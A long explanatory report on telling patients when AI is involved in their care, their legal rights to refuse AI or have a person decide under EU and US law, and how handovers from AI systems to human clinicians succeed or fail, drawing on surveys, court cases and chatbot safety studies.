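Patients who aren't told that AI is involved will also struggle to use other European rights, such as those under Article 22 of the GDPR (on automated decisions) and Article 86 of the AI Act (on explanations), because they don't know that there is a decision to question.

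| Rule | Who has the duty | What triggers it | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utah HB 452 | Supplier of a mental health chatbot | First access, a gap of seven days, or a question from the user | Up to $2,500 per violation |
| Utah SB 226 | Businesses and licensed professionals using generative AI | A question from the consumer, or a high-risk interaction | Up to $2,500 per violation |
| California AB 3030 | Hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices | A clinical communication from generative AI that no licensed provider has reviewed | Action against the facility's license, or discipline by a medical board |
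| California SB 243 | Operator of a companion chatbot | A risk that users will think it is human, or a user known to be a minor | Injured users can sue for $1,000 per violation, or for their actual losses if greater |
| California AB 489 | Developers and deployers | Implying that a licensed human provides the care (a ban, with no duty to notify) | Action by the licensing board |
| Texas AI governance law | Health care providers | AI used in a health service or treatment | Up to $200,000 per violation |
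| Texas SB 1188 | Health care practitioners | AI used for diagnosis | Up to $250,000 per violation |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Developers | Direct interaction with a person, unless the AI is obvious | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(11), from December 2027 | Deployers | An Annex III system that makes or assists a decision about a person | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

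### Ratings with and without a label

Clinics may resist labels because they expect patients to think less of a message from AI. The best test of this is *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025). It surveyed 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University's health system in North Carolina in late 2023. Each member received up to three imaginary exchanges with a clinic, about a prescription refill, a side effect and a possible cancer on a scan.

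Either a physician or GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, wrote the clinic's reply. The researchers then randomly labeled each reply as written by a human, labeled it as written by AI, or left it unlabeled, so some labels were false. This let them separate the effect of the label from the effect of the writing's quality.

Participants preferred the AI's writing to the physicians', rating it 0.30 points higher for satisfaction on a five-point scale and 0.43 points higher for how cared for they felt. But an AI label lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with a human label and by 0.09 points compared with no label. Overall, 78% were satisfied with replies labeled as AI, 82% with those labeled as human and 81% with those that had no label.

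The AI label lowered scores by less than half as much as AI authorship raised them. If the two effects are additive, and the study found no sign that they aren't, a truthfully labeled AI reply would score about 0.17 points higher than a truthfully labeled human one. A clinic that worries about patient satisfaction therefore has little reason to hide its use of AI.

The AI's advantage may come partly from writing more. *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages* also found higher satisfaction with AI replies, which averaged 1,471 characters, compared with 254 for clinicians' replies. Longer replies from clinicians got higher ratings. A busy doctor can't easily write six times as much, so the advantage is real for patients even if it has little to do with better medical care.

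Replies with a human label and replies with no label scored about the same. Cavalier and colleagues suggest that people assume a human wrote a message unless someone tells them otherwise. If so, the woman in the potassium example would probably mistake the AI's message for one from her doctor or nurse and see no reason to ask for a person.

The participants also ranked five ways of disclosing AI, but asking patients which notice they like best is a poor way to find one that informs them. The favorite, with 33% of first choices, was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." That wording is reassuring, but it is misleading if the AI wrote the whole draft and the doctor only approved it. It probably wouldn't satisfy AB 3030 either, because the disclaimer has to indicate that generative AI produced the message.

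These results are limited because the participants were volunteers, older and better educated than the members who didn't respond, and no one's own health was at stake. People have since had three more years to get used to AI. Cavalier and colleagues expected familiarity to weaken the effect of a label, but support fell in Ohio State's polls between 2024 and 2026, which makes this less certain.

### Consent before and after the details

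A fuller notice had a much larger effect in a study at NYU Langone Health in New York. In *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues (2025) examined how clinicians and patients handle consent to ambient scribes. They observed and interviewed 18 clinicians, and surveyed 103 patients who reported having a visit that used such a tool.

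Eighty-four of the patients (81.6%) consented to the technology when given a brief description of it, but only 57 (55.3%) did when given details of the AI's features, the data storage and the companies involved. The survey relied partly on hypothetical scenarios, and Lawrence and colleagues caution that their study can't establish cause and effect. It also can't show which detail put people off.

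Privacy is the most likely reason many patients changed their minds after getting the longer description. Three-quarters of the patients were comfortable with their physician using the tool, but 59% did not want the company behind it to have their data. Nearly all thought that how the audio would be used, where it would go and who could access it were important to their decision, and the longer description gave them some of that information. Their change of mind probably means that about a quarter of the patients had agreed to something they would have refused if they had known more about it, rather than that the longer description was a bad one.

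The result gives hospitals an incentive to say as little as the law allows. If a fuller notice had a similar effect on an AI triage line, many more callers would ask for a nurse, and the hospital would need enough nurses to answer them. A hospital can satisfy AB 3030 with a notice that contains a disclaimer and a phone number but nothing about data or accuracy, so patients can ask for a person but are given few reasons to do so.

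Actual refusals can be far rarer than the NYU survey suggests. Lawrence and colleagues cite a report from Kaiser Permanente in California, where fewer than 0.5% of patients refused an AI scribe over more than 2.5 million uses. Kaiser informed patients with signs or a verbal explanation. Patients may have been happy with the tool, especially if they trusted their doctor. But some may have felt unable to object. As one NYU physician put it, "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?" Others may have missed the sign.

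A low refusal rate doesn't prove that a notice is working. A clinic could learn more by asking patients after the visit whether they knew AI was recording.

### Whether patients read the notice

Little direct evidence shows whether patients read routine notices about AI. The labels in the Duke survey changed people's ratings, so some participants must have noticed them, but they had been asked to read the messages and give an opinion. Patients at a clinic may pay less attention. The NYU physician who doubted that patients would refuse their doctor in person also said that people sometimes agree to forms without reading them, much as Ploug and Holm predicted.

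A form sent before the appointment gives patients time to think, but they can easily skip it. They are less likely to miss a question from the doctor, but it takes up part of a short visit and puts them under pressure. Some patients and clinicians at NYU suggested that the front desk ask instead. Lawrence and colleagues recommend informing patients twice, before the visit and again just before the recording starts.

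Utah requires a truthful answer when a user asks whether a chatbot is AI. A user who asks will almost certainly read the answer, which gives this rule an advantage over a banner. But it only helps people who already suspect that they are talking to a machine, so it can't replace a notice at the start.

### The case against disclosing everything

AI is now so widely used in medicine that requiring providers to disclose every use would put a label on nearly everything. Patients would learn to ignore the labels, including the few that might have changed their decisions. Telling patients that a clinic uses a spell-checker would be of no use to them, and a third of adults in Pew's survey saw no need for notice when AI schedules an appointment.

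In a related objection discussed by Cavalier and colleagues, the bioethicist Blumenthal-Barby argues that telling patients only that AI is in use means little to them, while explaining its technical details, risks and benefits may overwhelm people who trust their clinicians to choose well. Disclosure can also alarm people needlessly. One NYU physician found that asking for permission was enough to make some patients suspicious.

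Cavalier and colleagues favor disclosure, though they accept that it slightly lowers satisfaction. They argue that patients have a right to know where information about their care comes from, and that hiding the source would add to the power clinicians already have over them. This argument is persuasive for a message about a possible cancer, but much less so for an appointment reminder.

A patient doesn't need to understand a language model to decide whether she wants to talk to a nurse, which weakens the objection about technical detail. She needs to know what the AI is doing, who is responsible for the result and how to reach a person. A clinic can explain that in two sentences and put information about data and accuracy on a separate page for anyone who wants it.

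A sensible test is whether knowing about the AI would let the patient do anything differently. Someone who learns that AI wrote the explanation of her lab results can call and ask a nurse to go through them. A patient in a hospital that uses a prediction model can ask the doctor how much the prediction affected her care. Knowing that AI booked the appointment changes nothing for most people, although a patient who can't use the booking system still needs a phone number. This test would require more notice than AB 3030 does for tools that only clinicians see, and less notice for administrative work than Pew's respondents said they wanted.

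Knowing that AI is involved can also change what patients tell their doctors. In the NYU survey, 35% of patients said they would censor themselves if an AI scribe was recording a conversation about mental health, and 41% said the same about sexual health. Withholding notice would prevent this self-censorship only by hiding a recording that patients might object to. Lawrence and colleagues suggest a partial opt-in, under which a patient could accept the scribe for a routine checkup but have the doctor turn it off for a mental health assessment.

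## Legal rights to refuse AI or have a person decide

Patients who know that AI is involved in their care may want to refuse it or have a person decide instead. Data protection law, the EU's AI Act, American health law and bans on AI therapy can each help some of them. How much these laws help depends on the situation, so I will apply them to two imaginary patients.

Marta goes to an emergency department with stomach pain. The hospital's AI system uses her answers and vital signs to put her in the low-urgency queue, and a triage nurse approves the placement. Marta wants a nurse or doctor to assess her afresh. Jonas has depression and pays for an app in which an AI system provides therapy. No clinician reads his conversations, and he wants a human therapist.

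### The GDPR's rule on automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions about a person that an organization bases solely on automated processing, if they change the person's legal position or affect them to a similar extent. The article is worded as a right, but an organization that makes such a decision breaks the law even if the person never invokes that right, unless an exception applies.

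There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorizes it, or the person explicitly consents. An organization that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*).

The rule for health data is stricter, and a contract is not enough. An organization can use such data in a solely automated decision only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and it needs suitable safeguards in both cases. If Marta's hospital removed the nurse and let the AI assign the queue, it would need her explicit consent or a law that allowed this.

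Consent would be a weak legal basis for using AI in an emergency department. Van Kolfschooten (2024) points out in *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right* that ticking a box does not count as explicit consent, and that patients often have no real choice if they want adequate treatment. Unlike informed consent in health law, consent under the GDPR does not require access to alternative treatment.

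### The SCHUFA judgment

The leading case on Article 22 is the CJEU's *Case C‑634/21* (2023). The EU's highest court considered the complaint of a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told the woman her score but would not reveal how it had weighed the information. It argued that its clients made the actual decisions.

The CJEU held that the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the customer might not get an explanation from anyone, because the agency would have no duty to give one and the bank would not know how the agency had calculated the score.

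Marta could be in a similar position if her hospital buys its triage system from another company. The hospital may not know why the system rated her low-urgency, and the company that knows how the system works doesn't treat her.

Patients can therefore use the judgment to argue that an AI recommendation can be a decision even when a clinician makes the final choice. Van Kolfschooten gives the example of a system that advises on whether a patient is eligible for a clinical trial.

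### Why a clinician's sign-off usually blocks the claim

The word "solely" is a difficulty for Marta because a nurse approved her category. European data protection authorities have tried to stop organizations from using token human reviews to avoid the rule. Their guidelines require meaningful involvement by someone competent to change the decision.

Even so, Ankolekar (2026) notes in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* that most clinical AI falls outside Article 22 because a clinician formally makes the decision. Human oversight meant to protect patients can therefore weaken their legal claim to an explanation.

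Marta could use SCHUFA to argue that the nurse's approval shouldn't matter. The evidence in that case was about what banks did with low scores, and a hospital's records contain similar evidence. Nurses are clearly making decisions if they change the AI's category for one patient in ten, but they look more like the banks if they change it for one in a thousand. A low figure alone would not prove her case, because the nurses might be checking carefully and finding that the AI is usually right. Van Kolfschooten expects that whether a reviewing clinician really decides will have to be settled case by case.

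The claim is easier to make when nobody reviews the AI's output. Van Kolfschooten describes a possible AI insulin system that learns a patient's habits and delivers doses without anyone's approval. Such a system would act alone, and its effect on the patient would obviously be significant.

### What human intervention would give the two patients

Suppose Marta's hospital did fully automate triage, with her consent. She could then ask for human intervention, and a nurse would have to review the AI's decision and be able to change or confirm it. By then the system would already have processed her data, and she might have spent an hour in the wrong queue.

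Article 22 therefore offers patients human review but, as van Kolfschooten puts it, no right to human decision-making "instead of" automated decision-making. Under the other safeguards, the hospital must let Marta express her view but does not have to act on it, and it might even be able to handle a challenge to the decision automatically.

Jonas's case isn't complicated by a clinician's involvement, but he may have trouble identifying a decision. A chatbot's reassuring reply is hard to describe as one. If the app classifies him as not at risk of suicide and so alerts nobody, that seems much closer to a decision, since the CJEU interprets the term broadly and the effect on him could be enormous.

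The company would probably rely on Jonas's explicit consent, which would entitle him to have a person review the risk assessment but not to have that person treat his depression. He could withdraw his consent, but he would then probably lose the app without a replacement. If Jonas were a child, he would have another argument, because the GDPR's preamble states that automated decisions of this kind should not concern children. The preamble guides courts but does not bind them as an article does.

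### A reading of Article 22 for health care

Van Kolfschooten proposes a "health-conformant" reading of Article 22, based on the values behind patients' rights, such as autonomy and dignity. This reading would allow automated medical decisions, with conditions and safeguards suited to medicine. It might eventually lead to an EU-wide right for patients not to be subject to such decisions.

The GDPR is a practical starting point because every EU country has a data protection authority that can take up a complaint, and health care institutions have data protection officers. It also requires organizations to give people workable ways to use their rights. For example, an insulin system could record the reasons for a dose and let the patient ask about it on the same screen.

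A court that adopted this reading might examine more closely whether the nurse had assessed Marta, and might expect the hospital to offer her a person before the AI's decision delayed her. SCHUFA supports this reading, because the court there interpreted the rule broadly to stop organizations from getting around it. But a court can't ignore the word "solely". If a nurse examined Marta and agreed with the AI, the nurse would still have made the decision, however broadly the court read Article 22.

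New legislation, such as the charter proposed in van Kolfschooten's *Towards an EU Charter of Digital Patients’ Rights* (2024), could avoid that problem. Its right to meaningful human contact would matter most to Jonas, who complains that he has nobody to talk to.

### Changes to Article 22 in Brussels and London

The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, the proposal would end the current approach, which treats automated decisions as prohibited with limited exceptions. The change could weaken the argument that patients are protected without having to object.

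The change may not survive, because EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text among the member states appeared to have dropped it. The member states agreed their position on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that negotiations between the EU institutions come next. Article 22 remains in force in the meantime.

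The United Kingdom has already replaced its version of the rule on automated decisions. Since February 5, 2026, organizations there may make significant automated decisions if they provide safeguards, but Rijo notes an exception for health data and other sensitive data. The new text, in *Rights of the data subject*, treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling.

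The stricter rule could apply to DERM, a system that discharges some NHS patients with harmless skin lesions without a dermatologist reviewing them. Such a discharge seems to be a significant decision that a machine makes using health data. If so, the hospital needs a specific legal ground for it, but having one would not oblige the hospital to offer every patient a dermatologist.

### Oversight and explanation under the AI Act

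The EU's AI Act mostly regulates the companies that make AI systems and the organizations that use them. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The Act separately requires organizations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

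If Marta's triage system is high-risk, someone must be able to overrule it. But Article 14 allows that person to supervise the system from another building, and it does not give Marta a way to contact them or require them to act when she asks.

Article 86 lets patients themselves ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the patient believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 can apply when a human makes the final decision, so the nurse's approval would not block Marta's request.

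Article 86 of the AI Act and the duty to inform patients in Article 26(11) cover only the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which leaves out most AI medical devices. Ankolekar writes that the Act gives patients legal grounds to seek explanations of AI-driven medical recommendations, while van Kolfschooten writes that Article 86 excludes decisions made with AI medical devices. Van Kolfschooten is right about most diagnostic AI, but Annex III does include some systems that matter to patients.

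| AI system | How the AI Act classifies it | Can the patient use Article 86? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency triage | High-risk under Annex III | Yes, though less clearly if it is also a medical device |
| Deciding eligibility for public health services | High-risk under Annex III | Yes |
| Pricing health insurance | High-risk under Annex III | Yes |
| Reading mammograms | Usually high-risk under Annex I, as a medical device | No |
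| Therapy app sold as a medical device | Usually high-risk under Annex I | No |
| General chatbot that someone uses for emotional support | Usually not high-risk | No |

Marta therefore has a reasonable claim to an explanation, but Jonas probably does not, and his app might avoid the high-risk rules. Capella's *How does Generative AI Affect Patients' Rights?* explains that general-purpose AI is classified by its application, and that medical device law depends on a product's intended purpose. A company that markets an app for "wellbeing" may face fewer duties than one that markets the same conversations as treatment for depression.

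Neither patient can rely on the postponed high-risk rules yet. The rules for Annex I systems will be delayed even longer, until August 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*. Article 86 depends on the same high-risk classification, so patients probably cannot use it before December 2027.

An explanation could help Marta. If she learned that the AI had treated her normal temperature as reassuring, she could tell the nurse that she had taken a drug that lowers fever. But Article 86 entitles her only to the explanation, and neither it nor Article 14 gives patients a right to care from a person.

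### Consent and emergency care in the United States

In the United States, adults with decision-making capacity can generally refuse treatment, including treatment that an AI system recommends. State informed consent law also requires doctors to explain a treatment's main risks and alternatives. These rules developed around the proposed treatment, not how the doctor chose it. Unless a statute requires it, a doctor may therefore have no clear duty to mention the AI, let alone work without it.

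The Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act of 1986 would probably help a patient seeking emergency care at an American hospital more than any law on AI. It requires hospitals that accept Medicare and have an emergency department to offer a medical screening examination to anyone who comes there seeking care. Federal rules refer to an individual whom the hospital has designated as qualified to perform the examination, which seems to mean a person. Triage does not count as this examination because it only determines the order in which patients are seen.

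So AI could influence how long Marta waits, but someone should still examine her. The law doesn't guarantee that she will be examined quickly, which is a serious weakness if the AI has missed a ruptured appendix. The law also doesn't help Jonas, who is at home with an app.

### Opting out of AI note-taking

Note-taking is the easiest use of AI to refuse. Ruppelt, Anthony and Farmer report in *Can I Opt Out of Having My Doctor Take Notes With AI?* that nearly a third of American physician practices use AI scribes. Clinicians commonly ask for spoken permission before turning the tool on. Eric Boose, a family physician at the Cleveland Clinic, told them that patients can ask to pause it at any point, for example to discuss something sensitive. If a patient declines altogether, the doctor will probably type the notes instead.

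Letting a patient refuse an AI scribe is often a matter of good practice more than a firm right, because state rules on recording conversations vary. Refusing the scribe also gives the patient more control over their data than complaining later. Once a company has removed identifying details, it may be able to use data from the visit to improve its software without telling the patient.

Illinois gives therapy patients a stronger right. A licensed therapist who wants to use AI to help record or transcribe a session must first tell the client in writing that AI will be used and why, and get the client's consent. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent, and the client can later withdraw consent. If Jonas found a human therapist in Illinois, he could keep AI out of the recording and still have his session.

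Nobody has to find another person when the client refuses, which makes note-taking a poor model for AI that has replaced the clinician.

### Colorado's appeal to a person

Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI, as originally passed, covered AI that played a substantial part in important decisions, including whether to provide health care services and on what terms. A person who received an unfavorable decision would be able to appeal, with human review if technically feasible. The deployer could withhold the appeal when it was not in the person's best interest, such as when a delay might endanger their life.

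The legislature has since postponed and amended the law, so the original appeal may no longer be available to patients. The 2024 version is still a useful example of how a state might write such a right, and of the right's limits.

Marta would have had to show that a place in the low-urgency queue was an unfavorable decision about providing care. Even then, an appeal is a slow remedy for someone in an emergency department. The law also exempted some AI recommendations that a health care provider has to put into effect, so the nurse's involvement could again have counted against Marta. Jonas would have had little to appeal, because the app had not refused him anything. It offered the service he had paid for, but he wanted a different one.

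California's privacy regulator has issued rules on automated decision-making technology, and the duties they impose apply from January 1, 2027, according to Rijo. The rules cover some decisions about health care services. But the state's privacy act exempts much of the medical information that hospitals hold, so the rules may do more for customers of consumer apps than for hospital patients.

### Insurance denials

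American lawmakers have been more willing to require a person to make the decision when an insurer refuses to pay. California, for example, requires a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to decide any denial based on medical necessity. This fits Pew's finding that people are least willing to let AI decide insurance claims.

A bill in Congress would apply a similar rule nationally. Representative Greg Landsman, a Democrat from Ohio, introduced the Doctors Not AI Act on September 1, 2026. According to Skeete's summary in *Doctors Not AI Act of 2026*, a licensed health professional would have to personally decide any denial that involves medical judgment. The professional could not presume the AI was right and would have to evaluate the patient independently. The denial notice would have to disclose whether the insurer used AI, what the AI did, and the reviewer's credentials.

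The bill has only been introduced, so patients can't rely on it. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, Marta has to argue about whether a person's involvement was meaningful. The bill would address this weakness more directly by requiring the person to make an independent judgment, though it might be just as difficult to find out whether they did.

The bill would also help Jonas if he found a therapist and his insurer refused to pay because the app was cheaper. A clinician would have to make that decision, though the clinician could still refuse. The bill would also apply the rules that stop insurers from restricting mental health care more than other care to the use of AI in such reviews. The right to have a human decide a claim is valuable mainly because these decisions affect access to treatment, and it doesn't make the reviewer the patient's clinician.

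A rule that requires a person to decide only denials still lets insurers approve straightforward claims automatically, and patients are unlikely to object to quick approvals. Critics of such rules argue that AI speeds up reviews and lowers costs, but that argument better supports letting AI approve claims than letting it deny them.

### Bans on AI therapy

Illinois and Nevada have gone further and allow only people to provide therapy. *Examples of State Regulation on Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), compiled by the Kansas board that licenses behavioral health professionals (BSRB), describes both laws and reproduces the Illinois text.

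In Illinois, only a licensed professional may provide therapy or offer it to the public. Therapists can use AI for administrative work such as scheduling and billing, and for support such as keeping records. They cannot let it make therapeutic decisions on its own, detect clients' emotions or mental states, or talk to clients therapeutically. A therapist must review and approve any treatment plan that AI generates. The state can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation.

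Illinois law forbids therapists to let AI interact directly with clients in therapeutic communication, and it makes no exception for close supervision. A clinic in Illinois therefore probably could not offer its clients a chatbot like Therabot, even if staff read every message as the researchers did in the trial. The board's summary makes the law sound less strict, describing a ban on AI-only therapy unless the AI is clearly tied to a licensed professional's oversight.

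Nevada's law prohibits AI systems from providing mental or behavioral health care, or claiming that they can. Human providers may use AI only for administrative tasks and must independently review its output. Violations can bring fines of up to $15,000.

Neither law would apply to Marta's stomach pain, but both would stop the company from offering Jonas AI therapy. They could also protect someone who already has a therapist. A clinic that can't replace its therapists with software has to keep employing them if it wants to keep providing therapy, so its patients keep a human option without having to ask for it.

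### A ban does not supply a therapist

Jonas has no therapist, and the Illinois law does not help him get one. It is meant to ensure that qualified professionals deliver therapy by restricting who may provide it, but it does not fund appointments, shorten waiting lists or require anyone to accept him as a patient. The fines go to the state, and the law gives Jonas no way to claim a session with a person. If he can't afford a therapist, the ban leaves him with neither the app nor a person to treat him.

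Supporters of the ban could answer that no therapy is better than dangerous therapy, which may be true for someone with severe depression whose chatbot handles suicidal thoughts badly. The argument is less convincing for people with milder symptoms, because people who used Therabot improved more than people on a waiting list. It also depends on Jonas no longer talking to AI, when he could easily switch to a general chatbot.

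It is unclear whether the Illinois law covers such chatbots. It exempts self-help materials that are available to the public and do not claim to offer therapy. A company could argue that its general assistant qualifies for this exemption, though a long conversation about a user's depression is quite different from a self-help book. If the argument succeeds, the ban could push people from products designed for mental health to general assistants.

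Illinois's ban could also rule out referral chatbots like those that help people in England reach human therapists. The state allows AI to identify and organize referrals, but a chatbot that asks about symptoms and responds with empathy may be engaging in therapeutic communication. Utah's exemption for referral software is a better approach.

A state that wants patients to have human therapists could combine narrower restrictions on AI with a duty to provide human therapists. For example, it could let a clinic offer AI therapy only if the clinic also had therapists who were taking patients, and require it to publish their waiting times. This would cost more than a ban, and some clinics might respond by offering neither AI nor human therapy. But the rule would let Jonas ask a particular clinic for a particular service, which he can't do under the Illinois law.

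### A person on request

None of the AI laws described here would entitle Jonas to a therapist if he asked for one, or require Marta's hospital to assess her without AI if she preferred that. California's AB 3030 comes closer than most, but the person a patient reaches under it does not have to take over the patient's care.

Utah's agreement with Legion has a more useful provision, because a patient can get human review by asking, without showing that the AI made a mistake or that a decision was fully automated. However, the provision is a condition of Legion's permission to operate, so patients of other services can't rely on it.

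## Handing a patient over from AI to a person

Legion, a company whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions in Utah, has a process for patients to ask for human review. Someone then has to pick up the request, find out what the patient has already told the AI, and reach the patient before they give up. The handover can fail at any of these steps, often without the failure appearing in the company's records.

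### What starts a handover

A patient's request is the simplest trigger for a handover, but software can still miss it. Suppose a hospital's voice agent calls a patient named Tomas to prepare him for dialysis, and he would prefer to talk to a nurse. He might ask "is there anyone there I could check with?" and get another question in reply. The hospital's log would show an ordinary completed call. To find such failures, someone has to listen to a sample of calls and compare the requests in them with the handovers in the log.

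The software's own uncertainty is a less dependable trigger for a handover, because a system can give a wrong answer a high confidence rating. If the agent mishears the name of Tomas's blood thinner but rates what it heard as certain, it will continue without passing the call to a person. When the hospital later finds errors, it can check how many came from calls the system had rated as certain.

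Danger signs have to trigger a handover even if the patient hasn't asked for one. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) describes how this works in Sona, a mental health chatbot. Sona alerts clinicians if a user reports thoughts of death or self-harm on a questionnaire. In the second phase of the study, a language model also read each conversation after it ended and sent an alert if it found signs of suicidal thoughts. When the researchers tested this model on dialogues that experts had labeled, it flagged all 58 with active suicidal thoughts and only two of the 309 with no warning signs.

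The model reads the conversation after it ends, so the user may have put the phone away before a clinician knows anything is wrong. The researchers looked for missed cases only among users who had already set off an alert, so they couldn't estimate how often the system misses someone in real use. Reviewing a random sample of conversations without alerts would give a better estimate.

During an outage, the AI can't hand anyone over, so the route to a person must not depend on it. If the voice agent crashes, the phone system could put Tomas through to the dialysis unit. Otherwise, the hospital may first learn of the problem when patients arrive unprepared. Staff can test this by switching the agent off for ten minutes and seeing where the calls go.

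### From the alert to the person

Sona's alerts went to a group chat for clinicians, and whoever took a case posted an eyes emoji to tell the others. Clinicians in a group chat could each assume someone else had responded, so Sona kept sending reminders until one of them recorded what had happened. All 365 alerts in the study had a recorded outcome, but an outcome can be "no answer", so complete records don't show that patients reached anyone.

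In the second phase, clinicians were on duty 24 hours a day, five days a week. Sona scheduled its questionnaire for those hours, but users could mention suicidal thoughts at any time, and eight of the 50 alerts from conversations came on weekends. A deployer can find gaps like this by sorting its alerts by day and hour.

The person who takes over also needs to know what the patient has said. An AI-written summary is quick to read, but it could give the wrong name for Tomas's blood thinner without any sign that it might be wrong. A nurse who also has the transcript or recording can check the summary against it. If the nurse receives none of these, Tomas has to start again, and the hospital will probably find out that he did only by asking him.

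Some repetition is useful, though. Sona's clinicians treated an alert as a reason to call the user, not as an assessment. If the user agreed, they asked a standard set of questions about suicide. In the second phase, 30 of the 71 completed assessments were negative, and one found an immediate risk. That user had not responded to calls, emails or texts after an earlier alert. After another alert a month later, the user replied to a text and described a concrete plan. The clinician contacted the county crisis service, which arranged for police to check on the user in person.

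In both phases, clinicians first tried to reach users an average of about 11 minutes after an alert. But in the first phase they reached only 25 of 81 people (31%). Of the 56 they never reached, 48 kept using the chatbot and had 444 more conversations with it. Glasner and colleagues warn that continued use does not show that these people were safe.

Somebody has to be responsible for the patient between the alert and the moment a named clinician accepts the case. The deployer is the obvious choice, since the patient may not know about the alert. Recording who is responsible at each moment would make it possible to find periods when nobody was. Shutting the chatbot off after an alert could take away the only thing a frightened user is willing to talk to. It's probably better to keep it running, tell the user when a clinician will call, and have a clinician watch any new conversation.

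### A number, a callback or a live transfer

The simplest design is to show the patient a telephone number or a link. Most of the evidence on how many people use one comes from suicide prevention services, not from AI care. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* reports a Dutch online trial in which a web page ended with a direct link to a helpline. The link was used by 33.1% of the intervention group and 35.7% of the control group, and most of the others left the page. *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* describes an automated tool that pointed people to crisis services. Nobody reported using these services in the follow-up survey, although three people had reported doing so in daily surveys. The most common reason for not using them, given in 46% of responses, was that people didn't think it would help, while 20%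 mentioned too much time and effort.

A second design puts the patient in a message queue, and a person replies later. The Sona study is the closest evidence. It involves AI, but the clinicians were following up alerts instead of answering requests. In the first phase, only two of the 56 people who didn't answer the phone acknowledged the follow-up email. In the second phase, the clinicians added text messages and reached 73 of 172 people (42%). Texts accounted for 28 of their 98 successful contacts and emails for five. Texting may not explain the whole improvement, because the second group had worse symptoms to begin with.

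These figures probably understate how many patients would complete a callback they had asked for. Some of Sona's users may have been avoiding the clinicians, and at least 60% of the people reached in each phase were already getting mental health care. Seven users gave interviews after an alert. They generally appreciated the contact, but several were surprised by it, including some who remembered being notified that a clinician might call. One suggested telling users how soon to expect the call, which any message queue could do.

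In the third design, a live transfer, a person joins before the AI leaves, much like what clinics call a warm handoff. *Examining the Utility of a Telehealth Warm Handoff in Integrated Primary Care* describes a primary care doctor introducing the patient to a psychologist face to face during the visit, and most of the studies it cites suggest that this helps patients engage with treatment. Social care services have compared referring people directly with giving them a referral to follow up themselves. According to the review *Screening and Referral Care Delivery Services and Unmet Health-Related Social Needs*, one service raised the share of people who connected with the place they were referred to from 5% to 75% by switching to direct referral. In another study, the difference was smaller, 41% against 18%.

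| Design | Closest evidence | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number or link on the screen | Link to a Dutch suicide helpline | 33% to 36% used the link |
| Message or call later | Clinicians following up Sona's alerts | 31% reached, then 42% with texts added |
| Live transfer | Direct referral to social services | 75% connected in one study, 41% in another |

The entries in the table can't be ranked fairly, because clicking a link is easier than talking to a clinician, and a family looking for social services is in a very different position from someone who wants to die. Still, it makes sense that fewer people drop out when they have less to do themselves.

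Data from 988, the American suicide and crisis line, suggest that most people lost during a handover drop out before they make contact. SAMHSA's *2024 Performance Metrics* (2024), from the federal agency that oversees the line, shows that 988 answered 89% of calls in February 2024, after an average of 32 seconds. It answered 91% of chats and nearly all texts, though both took longer. Alabama Department of Mental Health's *988* (2026) reports that centers in the state answered 93% of contacts in June 2026, after an average of 17 seconds. If a third of the people who see a link use it and the line answers nine in ten of them, about 30% of those who see the link will reach a counselor. A live transfer could prevent much of the loss before contact, but only if someone is free to join.

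A person handed over to a crisis line may also need a second handover, from the line to health care. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* reviews a study of 654 callers whom an American line referred to health care in 2006 and 2007. About two weeks later, 41.9% had followed through on the referral, including 59.6% of those with insurance and 35.6% of those without.

### Whether chatbots recognize a crisis and act on it

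Glasner and colleagues cite a 2025 test in which none of 29 chatbots, some made for mental health, met the criteria for acceptably detecting and managing suicidal thoughts. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* found that chatbots' judgments matched experts' reasonably well when the risk was very high or very low, but that chatbots consistently failed to distinguish the levels in between. Deciding whether to bring in a person is hardest at those middle levels.

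More recent models are better at recognizing a crisis than at responding to it. In *DistressBench*, Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, in which clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the user's side. AI judges scored each conversation against its own checklist, which AI had drafted and clinicians had revised. The checklists covered things like identifying the danger, calming the user and referring them to help. The researchers had compared the AI judges' verdicts with clinicians'. The best model earned 88.4% of the available points and the median model 71.4%, compared with 98.7% for model answers that clinicians had revised.

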